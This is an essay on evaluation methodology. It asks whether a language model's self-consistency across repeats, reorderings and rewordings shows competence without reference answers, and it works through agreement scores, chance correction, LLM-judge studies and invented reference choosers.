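# Does self-consistency show that a model is competent? Testing the measure without reference answers

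## Judging competence when there are no answers to check against

Self-consistency measures how often a language model agrees with itself. An evaluator repeats a question, shuffles its options or rewords it, and counts how often the model makes the same choice. Evaluators often use this measure for tasks that have no answer key, because it doesn't need one. It is less clear what a high score means, since the model may be good at the task or may be consistently doing a different one.

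One example is the rating of philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains position texts and critiques of them, with each critique rated by hand on scales from 0 to 1. One position text recommends approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they approve of, partly because it lets them be honest without thinking strategically. A critique of this text describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. Her most honest ballot would name both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, so she still has to think strategically.

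Four raters gave one critique similar overall marks, between 0.27 and 0.35, but their marks for its strength (how successfully it attacks the point it picks out) ran from 0.55 to 0.94. No proof or experiment would settle which of them is right. Cooper and colleagues call a question "conceptual" when nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method for finding it is widely accepted, yet people can make progress by arguing. They also hold that single arguments are easier to judge than the conclusions they bear on, so their ratings have some value as a standard. But the ratings come from six people, who need 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique, and most arguments a model might be given have no expert rating.

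If someone slightly rewords the Alice critique and asks a model to rate both versions, people who disagree about whether the critique is strong or middling can still agree that both versions deserve the same mark. Caspar Oesterheld used consistency in a small experiment with reworded critiques because people often disagree about conceptual questions but are often confident, and agree, about how the answers to two related prompts should relate. The check also takes little work, since a model can write the paraphrases and a program can compare the marks.

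Other fields lack reference answers for other reasons. Developers often use one large language model (LLM) to grade another's output, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Human graders are slow and expensive, so the judge mostly works on material that no person has graded. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, starts from the worry that such a judge may be very stable and still disagree systematically with human raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes Sage, a test that uses no human annotation and measures only the judge's logical consistency. When a system may outperform its evaluators, a correct answer can exist that they cannot find. Few people could say whether a superhuman chess engine has judged a difficult position correctly, but anyone can check whether it gives the mirrored position the same chance of winning.

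### Competence, choosers and kinds of agreement

A reference answer is one that people accept as correct independently of the model under test. Competence means performing the task the evaluator intends, and performing it well. If an evaluator asks a model to grade the quality of critiques and it grades the fluency of their prose instead, it is not competent at the task, even if it grades fluency very well.

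A chooser is anything that selects one option from a fixed set, whether a model, a person, or a written rule such as "take the longest option". The same test can be applied to all of them. Anything that gives ratings on a scale with discrete steps is also a chooser. For example, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a judge that must give each critique a single digit from 0 to 9, which makes it a chooser with ten options.

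Self-consistency comes in three kinds, depending on what the evaluator changes. In one kind, repeated trials, the evaluator changes nothing. The same prompt can still produce different answers, because language models usually draw their output at random from possible continuations. Tiwari asked each judge to score every response three times and counted the responses for which all three scores were the same whole number.

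The evaluator can show the model the same options in a different order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) specifies that an answer is consistent if the model picks the same content, whatever its label. If the evaluator swaps options A and B and the model answers "B" both times, the model has changed its choice. Permutation consistency is the rate at which the model picks the same content across orderings.

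Reworded questions take more judgement, because somebody has to decide that two wordings are equivalent. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offer models a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. They treat "50% chance of 20 Tokens" and "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens" as the same gamble, and few people would object. They also try adding a sentence saying that a financial adviser will review the answer. Whether that leaves the question equivalent is debatable, since a sensible person might choose more carefully under review. Oesterheld let models write his rewordings but approved each one by hand. The evaluator still needs human judgement, but judging whether two questions are equivalent is usually easier than judging whether an answer is correct.

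Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general form that covers all of these. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two inputs and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the model's outputs. The evaluator names a relation $R$ between inputs (say, "$x_2$ rewords $x_1$") and a relation $S$ that the outputs should then have (say, "the two answers are the same"), and scores the pair by

$$\phi(x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2) = \mathbf{1}[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)] - 1.$$

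The bracket equals 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. $S$ can be a relation other than sameness. For example, the probability a model gives for A should be at least as high as the probability it gives for "A and B". The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so an evaluator can compute the score without an answer key, but two identical wrong answers score as well as two identical right ones.

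The terms can be confusing in two ways. Mikaelson and colleagues use "stability" for agreement across small changes, such as option order and phrasing, and "consistency" for agreement across larger ones, such as who receives the money. "Self-consistency" is also the name of a method for producing answers, better described as majority voting, which samples several answers to one question and returns the most common. *ETS* (2026) uses the term in this related sense, for a reward given to answers that agree with the consensus. Majority voting returns an answer even when the samples are divided. If twenty samples split eight, seven and five between three options, it returns the first option, even though the model's self-consistency on that question is poor.

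### The argument from consistency to competence

An evaluator who reads a high consistency score as a sign of competence is reasoning roughly like this:

1. A competent chooser gives the same answer to equivalent questions.
2. This model gives the same answer to equivalent questions.
3. Therefore this model is competent.

The conclusion does not follow. The error, called affirming the consequent, is to infer P from "if P then Q" and Q, even though something other than P may have produced Q.

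The position text of another item in the critique dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about what she believes already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because that premise only reports her belief. The moral assumption is in the claim that all her beliefs are true. Three expert raters gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9, on the ground that the premise contained a hidden moral claim.

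Suppose a model follows the rule behind that mistake and counts any premise that mentions an "ought" as a moral premise. It will rate the critique highly on every repeat and in every rewording that keeps the objection intact, so its ratings will be perfectly consistent but wrong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges more generally that steady ratings across rewordings do not prove that a judge reasons about content, because superficial cues can survive a paraphrase. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) extends this point to any task, arguing that a model's choices can depend reliably on a feature of the question that the experimenter does not care about.

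A consistency test is a safer way to fail models than to pass them. If competent choosers are consistent, a model that contradicts itself is not competent, at least on those questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) treats inconsistency as a good indicator that one cannot by default trust a model's reasoning on the questions concerned.

To conclude from a model's consistency that it is competent, one needs an extra premise, that no incompetent model likely to occur is equally consistent. The conclusion then follows, because the likely alternatives to competence would have scored lower. The premise covers only models likely to occur because one can always invent a rule that is perfectly consistent and useless, and such a rule doesn't undermine the argument if no real model behaves that way.

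Evidence of this kind comes in degrees, and Bayes' theorem shows how much rests on the extra premise:

$$\frac{P(\text{competent} \mid \text{consistent})}{P(\text{incompetent} \mid \text{consistent})} = \frac{P(\text{competent})}{P(\text{incompetent})} \times \frac{P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{competent})}{P(\text{consistent} \mid \text{incompetent})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is competent, and that 95% of competent models pass the consistency test. If only 10% of incompetent models pass, a pass raises the probability that the model is competent from 50% to about 90%. If 90% of incompetent models pass, the same score raises it to only about 51%.

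The extra premise has some plausibility, because a model that guesses will soon contradict itself, and one that reacts to particular words should become inconsistent when the wording changes. Oesterheld also hopes that pushing a model towards consistency on philosophical questions might make it think them through more carefully, though he names this as his main uncertainty. But a model can also learn shallow habits in training that it applies consistently. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that a judge might mistake fluent or confident prose for quality, and a light rewording would leave the fluency and confidence largely unchanged. Whether the premise holds is therefore an empirical question, which depends on which incompetent choosers actually occur and how consistent they are.

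### When a competent chooser changes its answer

The claim that competent choosers are consistent also needs an exception for ties. If two options are equally good, a competent chooser has no reason to stick to one of them. It might take whichever comes first, and so switch when the order changes, without choosing any worse. Huynh studies a task in which the chooser must convey a pair of objects to a listener by picking one description from a short fixed menu. Exact ties for the most informative description happen often enough in that task to need their own rule. An evaluator can excuse a switch between tied options only by knowing that they tie. Without reference answers, the evaluator usually lacks that knowledge too.

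Competent choosers can also be noisy. When the raters of the philosophical critiques disagreed widely, they discussed the case, and a rater who had overlooked a possible reading of the text could add a new rating. That person has then given two marks to one critique, and nobody would call them incompetent for it. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with the best possible judgement would score only about 85 out of 100 on agreement with the experts' ratings, because the ratings themselves are noisy. (Their estimate rests on differences between raters, so it does not isolate how much one rater wavers.)

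Oesterheld allows for noise by requiring only that two versions of a question get similar answers on average over many samples. A more careful first premise, and one much easier to accept, would be that when one option is clearly better than the rest, a competent chooser tends to pick it in every equivalent version of the question. This also means that a good but noisy rater can get a lower consistency score than a bad but steady one, so ranking models by consistency may put them in the wrong order.

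### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests have long described this distinction as one between reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what its user intends to measure. A bathroom scale that shows the same number whenever the same person steps on it is reliable. It may also be valid as a measure of weight, but not as a measure of fitness. Weighing the person again would never expose that problem, because the scale is working properly.

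Self-consistency is a form of reliability. Mikaelson and colleagues match repeated runs of one prompt with test-retest reliability, and changes of option order or phrasing with parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of a test. Wright et al. state the usual view that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and connect it with probability forecasts. A forecaster is coherent if the forecasts obey the rules of probability, so that the chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. We can check coherence from the forecasts alone, but to check calibration we also need to know whether it rained.

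The Alice critique, unlike a weather forecast, has no later outcome to check it against. One way to test whether a consistency score is a valid measure of competence is to build reference choosers, which follow rules the evaluator knows exactly and are scored the same way as the model. One might pick at random, and another might pursue a stated goal as well as the available options allow. These choosers are not an answer key, since nobody has to claim that any of their rules is the right one, but they give the evaluator something to compare the model with. If a highly self-consistent model gets no closer to the stated goal than random picks do, its consistency is no evidence that it is pursuing that goal.

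## How consistency is scored, and which choosers score well

An evaluator has to decide how to score consistency before comparing a model with reference choosers. Researchers use several scores, and the same chooser can look steady on one and erratic on another.

### From letters to a score

Goliakova, Renard and colleagues give the example of a school science question about what forms new soil fastest (*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, 2025). Option A is a rotting log, B a stream, C a rock in a garden and D waves on a beach. If the evaluator reverses the order of the options, a model that answers "A" and then "D" has chosen the log both times.

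The evaluator therefore records the order of the options on each trial and converts the model's letter back into the option it stood for. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* writes this step as $z = m_\tau(\ell)$, where $\tau$ is the order the model saw, $\ell$ is the letter it gave, and $z$ is the option it chose. All later scoring uses $z$ and ignores the letter.

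Suppose a model answers one question $K$ times and picks option $i$ on $n_i$ of those trials. The majority share is the fraction of trials on which it gave its most common answer. Pairwise agreement, or agreement for short, is the chance that two different trials, drawn at random, have the same answer:

$$\text{majority share} = \frac{\max_i n_i}{K}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{K(K-1)}.$$

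If the model picks the log seven times out of ten, the stream twice and the rock once, its majority share is 0.70. Its agreement is $(42 + 2 + 0)/90$, or about 0.49. An all-or-nothing score counts the question as consistent only if all ten answers match, so this question fails. To score a whole test, the evaluator averages one of these scores over the questions. When the trials differ in the order of the options, average agreement is called permutation consistency.

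The number of trials affects the three scores differently. If a chooser tosses a coin between two options three times, at least two of its answers must match, so its majority share averages 0.75. With more trials, that average falls towards 0.5. Its expected agreement is 0.5 for any number of trials. The all-or-nothing score gets harder to pass as trials are added. A random chooser with four options gives the same answer throughout on a quarter of questions after two trials, but on only one in 64 after four. Two consistency figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same score and, usually, the same number of trials.

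Four options can appear in 24 orders and six options in 720, so evaluators often try only a few. To test how much information this loses, Goliakova and colleagues ran ten small models on 17 tasks with the options in every possible order and recorded how often the answer changed at least once. Rates from only as many orders as there were options accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the full rates ($R^2$ > 0.9). Rates from two randomly chosen orders predicted the full rates much less well. An evaluator who uses only two orders, as Huynh does, can still estimate average agreement by using many items, but learns little about how stable the model is on any one item.

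### What repeats and reorderings can detect

Repeated trials measure test-retest reliability, and changes of order or wording measure parallel-forms reliability. A chooser can have the first without the second. For example, a judge that always prefers the first of two chatbot answers will give the same verdict on every repeat, as *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out, but it will reverse that verdict whenever the answers swap places.

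Their data include milder versions of this judge. They tested 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts have compared, and showed the models each pair in both orders. A judge that ignores position would prefer the first answer exactly half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, differed from an even split by 19 percentage points, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95.

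The results of repeated trials also depend heavily on temperature, a setting chosen by the evaluator that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, the model should always produce its most probable continuation. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, by asking it every question of a general-knowledge test ten times. The model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 53% of the questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Accuracy fell much less, from 59% to 43%, so the drop in consistency does not reflect an equally large drop in knowledge.

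*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, measures the same effect. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores, depending on the judge. A high test-retest score is therefore easy to get at a low temperature, and it reflects the setting more than the judge.

Reordering or rewording a prompt can reveal instability that repeating it understates. Mikaelson and colleagues estimated the sure payment that a model finds as attractive as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. For Claude Opus 5, this amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens when they repeated the same prompt. It moved by 0.95 tokens when they changed which option came first, and by 1.46 when they changed whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. These shifts are largest differences, so they are not directly comparable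 with the standard deviation, but they are large for a gamble worth ten tokens on average. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the corresponding figures were 0.002, 0 and 0. The paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but a higher score means more spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models compared.

A low permutation consistency doesn't tell the evaluator what went wrong. The model may be undecided between options, or it may have a habit of picking a certain letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to separate the two without an answer key. They ask each question once per rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so that every option appears once in every position. If the model sticks to one option throughout, its answers land once on each letter. Any unevenness in its letters must then come from questions on which its choice changed. They call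 the share of such questions the flip rate, and prove that

$$\text{SD of letter shares, all questions} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD of letter shares, flipped questions},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. Suppose one model changes its choice on 40% of questions and leans slightly towards A when it does, with an SD of 0.1. Another changes its choice on only 10% but then almost always says A, with an SD of 0.4. Both have an overall SD of 0.04, so an evaluator who looks only at how often each letter comes up would think them equally biased.

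This method detects a model's habit of favoring certain positions, but not its repeated mistakes. If the model picks the same wrong option in every rotation of a question, that question adds nothing to the flip rate or the unevenness.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Reordering the options exposes a model that always picks the first one, but not a model that always picks the same content. In the task that Huynh studies, many different items share the same menu of options. For items about size, the menu has six descriptions, ranging from the size of a grain of sand to the size of an aircraft carrier. A model that ignores the objects and answers "about the size of a football" for every pair will have perfect agreement in any order.

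Huynh's correction is to subtract the agreement that such a liking would produce by itself. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of all the model's answers, across all items and orders, that go to option $i$. Now imagine a chooser with the same frequencies that pays no attention to the item and draws each answer independently. On two trials with one item, it picks option $i$ both times with probability $q_i \times q_i$. The probability that its two answers match is the sum of these products over all options. If $A$ is the model's observed agreement, then

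$$\text{excess} = A - \sum_i q_i^2.$$

An excess above zero means that the model's answers for one item match each other more often than its overall habits would explain, which is evidence of item-sensitivity.

Take a model that picks one option on 93% of trials, whatever the item, and spreads the other 7% evenly over the remaining five. Its expected agreement is

$$0.93^2 + 5 \times 0.014^2 = 0.865 + 0.001 \approx 0.87.$$

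The correction subtracts the same 0.87, which leaves an excess of zero. An evaluator who instead compared the model with a random chooser, which agrees with itself one time in six, would credit the model with about 0.70 more agreement than chance. Huynh reports correcting an earlier version of the analysis on this point.

The excess can also fall below zero if a chooser switches between options more often than it would by drawing independently. For example, a chooser that always takes the first option has a negative excess if the evaluator puts a different option first on the second trial, because its two choices can then never match.

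Perfect agreement is 1, so a model with frequencies $q_i$ can have an excess of at most $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. Dividing by this maximum gives

$$\kappa = \frac{A - \sum_i q_i^2}{1 - \sum_i q_i^2}.$$

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters. Norman and colleagues write kappa as $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is chance agreement. Cohen's kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own frequencies. Here the same model acts as both raters, so one set of frequencies is used for both.

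Dividing the excess by its maximum matters when a model uses its options unevenly. A model that picks one option 93% of the time can have an excess of at most about 0.13, so an actual excess of 0.10 is about three quarters of the maximum. For a model that uses six options equally often, the maximum is 0.83, and the same excess is only 12% of it. Neither measure is better for every purpose. The excess measures how much the item changed the model's agreement in absolute terms, and $\kappa$ measures how close the model came to perfect agreement given how often it used each option. When nearly all answers go to one option, the maximum is small, so a few chance matches can change $\kappa$ a lot.

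*A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) applies a similar correction to models' labels for psychological themes in songs. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.82 for self-esteem but only 0.34 for the search for belonging, although their raw agreement on the second theme was fairly high. When one label is much more common than the other, two raters will often match just by using it. These figures compare two models, but the arithmetic is the same for one model's repeated labels. For marks on a numerical scale, an evaluator can make a comparable correction by dividing the disagreement between repeated marks by how much the marks vary overall.

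Excess works only if the same options recur across items. In an ordinary quiz, every question has its own options, so the evaluator can't measure how often the model picks "a rotting log" across questions. The evaluator can still count how often it picks each letter, but a rule such as "take the longest option" would pick a different text each time, and no table of option frequencies would reveal it. On Huynh's menu, the longest description is the same for every size item, so a chooser following this rule would always give the same answer and have zero excess.

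A low excess can also result from the set of items. If 93% of the items have the same best answer, a flawless chooser will pick that answer 93% of the time, and its excess can't be more than about 0.13, even though its agreement is perfect.

### How some invented choosers would score

The easiest way to see what these scores measure is to apply them to choosers whose rules are known. In items like Huynh's, the chooser sends a listener one of the six size descriptions to convey a pair of objects, such as a blanket and a mosquito. The evaluator shows each item twice, with the options in a new random order each time, and wants the chooser to send the description that helps the listener most.

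The posterior-maximising chooser does what the evaluator wants, since it picks the description that gives the listener the highest probability of the right pair. The fit-maximising chooser picks the description that is most accurate for that pair, even if it is just as accurate for many others. A third chooser uses only the first object, so it describes the blanket but not the mosquito. For simplicity, assume there are no ties and that each rule picks each description equally often over the whole test.

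| Chooser | Agreement | Chance agreement | Excess | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: always "football" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |
| "Football" on a random 93% of trials | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uniform random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always the first option shown | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fit-maximising | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Posterior-maximising | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
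| Reads only the first object | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Agreement alone puts the constant chooser level with the one that does the task. Excess corrects this and gives zero to every chooser in the table that ignores the objects. (The constant chooser has no $\kappa$ because the formula would divide zero by zero.)

The row for the chooser that always takes the first option depends on the test design. With two independent random orders, the same description comes first both times on one item in six, so agreement is 0.17. If the second order is always a rotation of the first, agreement is 0 and the excess is −0.17. If the evaluator repeats each item without reshuffling, this chooser agrees with itself every time, and its excess is 0.83 if different items start with different descriptions. That is the same excess as the posterior-maximising chooser's. Subtracting option frequencies removes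 the effect of a preference for certain options, but the evaluator has to change the order between trials to expose a preference for a position.

The last three rows are identical, although only one of these choosers does what the evaluator wants. Any deterministic rule based on an item's content picks the same option on both trials, even when the options are shuffled, so its agreement is 1. With six options and ten items, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, ways to assign an option to each item. All of them have perfect agreement, but only one matches the evaluator's intended rule on every item.

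Excess doesn't narrow this down, because for a deterministic rule it depends only on how often the rule uses each option. It can also rank the wrong rule first. Suppose the posterior-maximising chooser sends one description on half of the items and each of the other five on a tenth. Its chance agreement is then $0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.30$, and its excess is 0.70. The chooser that ignores the second object uses all six descriptions equally, so its excess is 0.83. Dividing excess by its maximum removes this unfairness only by giving both choosers a $\kappa$ of 1.

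Mikaelson and colleagues found something like this among real models. Most of the newest models they tested seem to calculate the average payoff of a gamble, and their choices barely depend on how the question is put. But models were also very stable in stories where a bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, even though they turned down gambles with a good average payoff. On a scale normalised to the size of the gamble, changes to the prompt moved the models' choices by 0.01 to 0.06 in these stories, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in stories where the bad outcome was just a lower number. They tentatively suggest that the threat of a disaster leads a model to apply one fixed rule, never to cross the threshold, and that any single rule produces stable answers if the model applies it every time. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the stability scores whether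 a model is calculating averages or avoiding disasters.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use two scores to check whether LLM judges respond to changes that matter. Invariance is high if the verdict stays the same when an edit should make no difference, and sensitivity is high if the verdict changes when an edit should change it. They prove that neither score determines the other. Judges with an invariance of at least 0.90 typically scored 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity. These judges tended to detect edits that broadened a claim, but mostly missed edits that expressed a stronger commitment to it. Anyone running this test has to decide which edits ought to matter, and that requires a view about what the task is.

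### A better chooser with a lower score

The last three choosers in the table have perfect agreement, so a competent but noisy chooser can score below them. Suppose a chooser picks the right description 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the five wrong ones at random, so that each wrong one has a probability of 4%. Its expected agreement is

$$0.8^2 + 5 \times 0.04^2 = 0.64 + 0.008 \approx 0.65.$$

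If the right answers are evenly spread over the six options, its excess is about 0.48 and its $\kappa$ about 0.58. The chooser that ignores half of the target scores higher on all three measures. An evaluator who compared the two on any of these measures would pick the one that follows the wrong rule, even if that rule gives the right answer on far fewer than 80% of the items.

The noisy chooser's errors are also much easier to correct. If the evaluator asks it nine times and takes the majority answer, the result will be right at least 98% of the time. The other chooser will give the same answer all nine times, so voting can't correct its errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes this problem in essay marking, where repeated scoring gave a more precise estimate of a mark that was biased in a direction specific to the judge.

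Tiwari found a small reversal of this kind between two real judges. LLaMA-3-8B gave a response the same score on all three repeats 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores correlated less well with human ratings and were further from them on average. On mathematical responses, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. This shows that such reversals can happen with real judges as well as invented choosers, though two judges are too few to establish how common they are.

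### Does full consistency exclude guessing?

Consistency might at least show that a model is not just guessing. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, make this argument for tests with an answer key. They give a model many versions of each question, shuffling the options, removing some of the wrong ones or replacing a wrong one with "none of the above". They take correct answers on every version as evidence of real knowledge.

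Two calculations support the claim. A random guesser with five options would get all ten trials right with a probability of only $(1/5)^{10}$, about one in ten million. A model would need a success rate above 0.9999 to be fully consistent over ten trials.

The first calculation is correct for a chooser that picks at random again on every trial, and a version of it works without an answer key. Ten random picks from five options all match, right or wrong, with probability $5 \times (1/5)^{10}$, or about one in two million. Ten matching answers therefore rule out the random chooser almost completely.

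But a student who has no idea and answers C every time is also guessing, and models can do the same. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 22% and each of the other four 19.5%. It is nearly indifferent, but if the evaluator runs the same prompt ten times at temperature 0, it will choose the 22% option every time. The ten answers are then one guess repeated. If that guess is uninformed, the chance that all ten are right is one in five, compared with about one in ten million for ten independent guesses. Shuffling the options helps if the model's slight preference comes from their positions, but not if it comes from the text of the option, such as its length.

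In a later paper, Pinhanez and colleagues, from the same IBM research group, provide evidence that models often repeat wrong answers. They go through the same derivation but consider requiring ten matching answers out of ten excessive, so they label a model "SURE" of a question if it gives the same answer at least nine times. They state that this does not make the answer correct. On a four-option test at temperature 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, was SURE of 99% of the questions, and it was SURE and wrong on 29% of all questions. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek was SURE of 74% and SURE and wrong on 33%, so it was right only 55% of the time when it was SURE. A random chooser would give at least nine matching answers on only about one question in 8,500, so guessing at random each time can't explain these errors.

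A model with a success rate of 0.9999 would get ten out of ten almost every time it tried, but a model with a much lower rate can do so once. If a model is right on 90% of trials with a certain question, it will get ten out of ten about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Even a model with a success rate of 74% would do so about one time in twenty. So if the trials are independent, ten correct answers are strong evidence against a success rate of one in five, but they don't show that the rate is anywhere near 0.9999.

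Cavalin and colleagues combine consistency with accuracy in a score called CoRA (Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy). Let $a$ be the fraction of original questions that the model gets right, and $b$ the fraction that it gets right in every version. Then

$$\text{CI} = 1 - (a - b), \qquad \text{CoRA} = a \times \text{CI},$$

where CI stands for "consistency index". On a set of medical exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.73$, which gives a CI of 0.88 and a CoRA score of about 0.74. MedLlama3, a smaller model trained on medical data, had $a = 0.74$ but $b = 0.18$, so its CI was 0.44 and its CoRA score 0.32. The second model's ordinary accuracy made it look much closer to the first than it was, and the new score is useful for showing this.

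However, both $a$ and $b$ count correct answers, so computing CoRA requires an answer key. CoRA also relies mostly on the key to separate good models from bad ones. A random chooser with five options would have $a = 0.20$ and $b$ close to 0, so its CI would be 0.80, far above MedLlama3's. A chooser that gives the same wrong answer in every version of every question has $a = b = 0$ and a perfect CI of 1. These two choosers get low CoRA scores, 0.16 and 0, only because the formula multiplies CI by accuracy.

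## How the three reference choosers are computed

Good and bad choosers can be equally consistent, so an evaluator has to score the options they choose to tell them apart. This normally requires an answer key, but Huynh's *Consistency Without Alignment* uses a task small enough for a program to calculate how good every possible choice is.

Huynh adapted the task from Deception: Murder in Hong Kong, a board game in which players communicate using a fixed menu of descriptions. The chooser sees two lists of ten objects and knows a secret pair, one object from each list. A listener sees the same lists but doesn't know which of the 100 possible pairs is the secret one. The chooser sends exactly one description from the menu to help the listener identify the pair. In the item with the blanket and the mosquito, the lists also include a biscuit, a parachute, a hula hoop and an ostrich. The menu offers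 "about the size of" a grain of sand, a chicken egg, a football, a washing machine, a taxi or an aircraft carrier.

The secret pair is the target, and the other 99 pairs are the distractors. One description will rarely identify the target for certain, so a good choice makes the target more probable. To prevent some shortcuts, Huynh ensures that the two lists never share an object and that no object's name appears inside the text of a description, even by accident. For example, "car" would be excluded because the word "carrier" contains it. The main analysis uses the menu about size, but there are three others, including one about whether things move.

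### How well a description fits a pair

The sizes come from human judgements collected for *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023). Online workers in the United States rated the usual size of 1,854 kinds of object. For each object, a worker clicked on a 520-unit line with nine familiar objects as landmarks, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier. The line then zoomed in around the click, and the worker marked the object's normal range of sizes. The midpoint of that range was the rating. After removing careless answers, the researchers averaged about 45 ratings for each object. The landmarks are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a given distance along the line represents roughly the same ratio of sizes everywhere.

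Huynh uses 1,118 of these objects and lets each description cover an interval of the line. An object inside the interval has a fit of 1. Outside it, the fit falls exponentially with the distance to the interval. If $d(o, x)$ is the distance from object $x$ to the interval of option $o$ (zero if $x$ is inside), then

$$f(o, x) = e^{-d(o, x)/w},$$

where the width $w$ sets how quickly the fit falls and is the same for every option. An object at a distance of $w$ has a fit of about 0.37, and one at twice that distance about 0.14.

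The exponential shape follows the universal law of generalization, a hypothesis by the psychologist Roger Shepard. When people learn that one thing has a property, they are less willing to extend it to things that seem less similar. Shepard proposed that this willingness falls exponentially with perceived distance. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) tested the hypothesis on photographs, with 605,019 human judgements, and found support for it.

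The target is a pair, so the two fits have to become one number. Huynh takes the smaller:

$$f(o, h) = \min\{f(o, x),\, f(o, y)\} \quad \text{for the pair } h = (x, y).$$

A description's fit to a pair is therefore its fit to the object it describes worse. "About the size of a grain of sand" may suit the mosquito quite well, but the blanket is so much larger than a grain of sand that the description's fit to the pair is close to zero. If Huynh had used the average instead, a description that fit one object perfectly and the other not at all would still have a fit of about 0.5.

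### The three rules

The random chooser picks every option with equal probability, so on the size menu each description has a chance of one in six. The fit-maximising chooser looks only at the target, $h^*$, and picks

$$o_{\text{fit}} = \arg\max_o f(o, h^*),$$

the option with the highest fit to it. Huynh calls the position of this chooser the salience pole.

The posterior-maximising chooser, whose position Huynh calls the Bayes pole, also considers what the listener will make of the description. Before the message arrives, the listener regards all 100 pairs as equally likely. The listener then weighs each pair by how well the description fits it. Bayes' theorem turns these weights into probabilities, and because the prior is uniform, it cancels:

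$$P(h^* \mid o) = \frac{f(o, h^*)}{\sum_{h} f(o, h)}.$$

The probability of the target is the option's fit to the target divided by its summed fit to all 100 pairs, including the target. The posterior-maximising chooser picks

$$o_{\text{post}} = \arg\max_o P(h^* \mid o).$$

Let $D(o)$ be the option's summed fit to the distractors. The listener's posterior probability is $f/(f + D)$. If every option had the same $D$, this fraction would rise with $f$, so the option that best fits the target would also have the highest posterior. The two maximising choosers can therefore differ only when $D$ differs between options. Even then they often agree, because an option that fits the target much better can have the highest posterior despite a larger $D$.

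This trade-off between describing something well and setting it apart comes from the rational speech acts (RSA) model. *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the model to explain how people choose and interpret words. In the model, a speaker imagines a listener who takes each word literally and considers all the objects it describes equally likely. The speaker then prefers words in proportion to the probability this listener would give the intended object.

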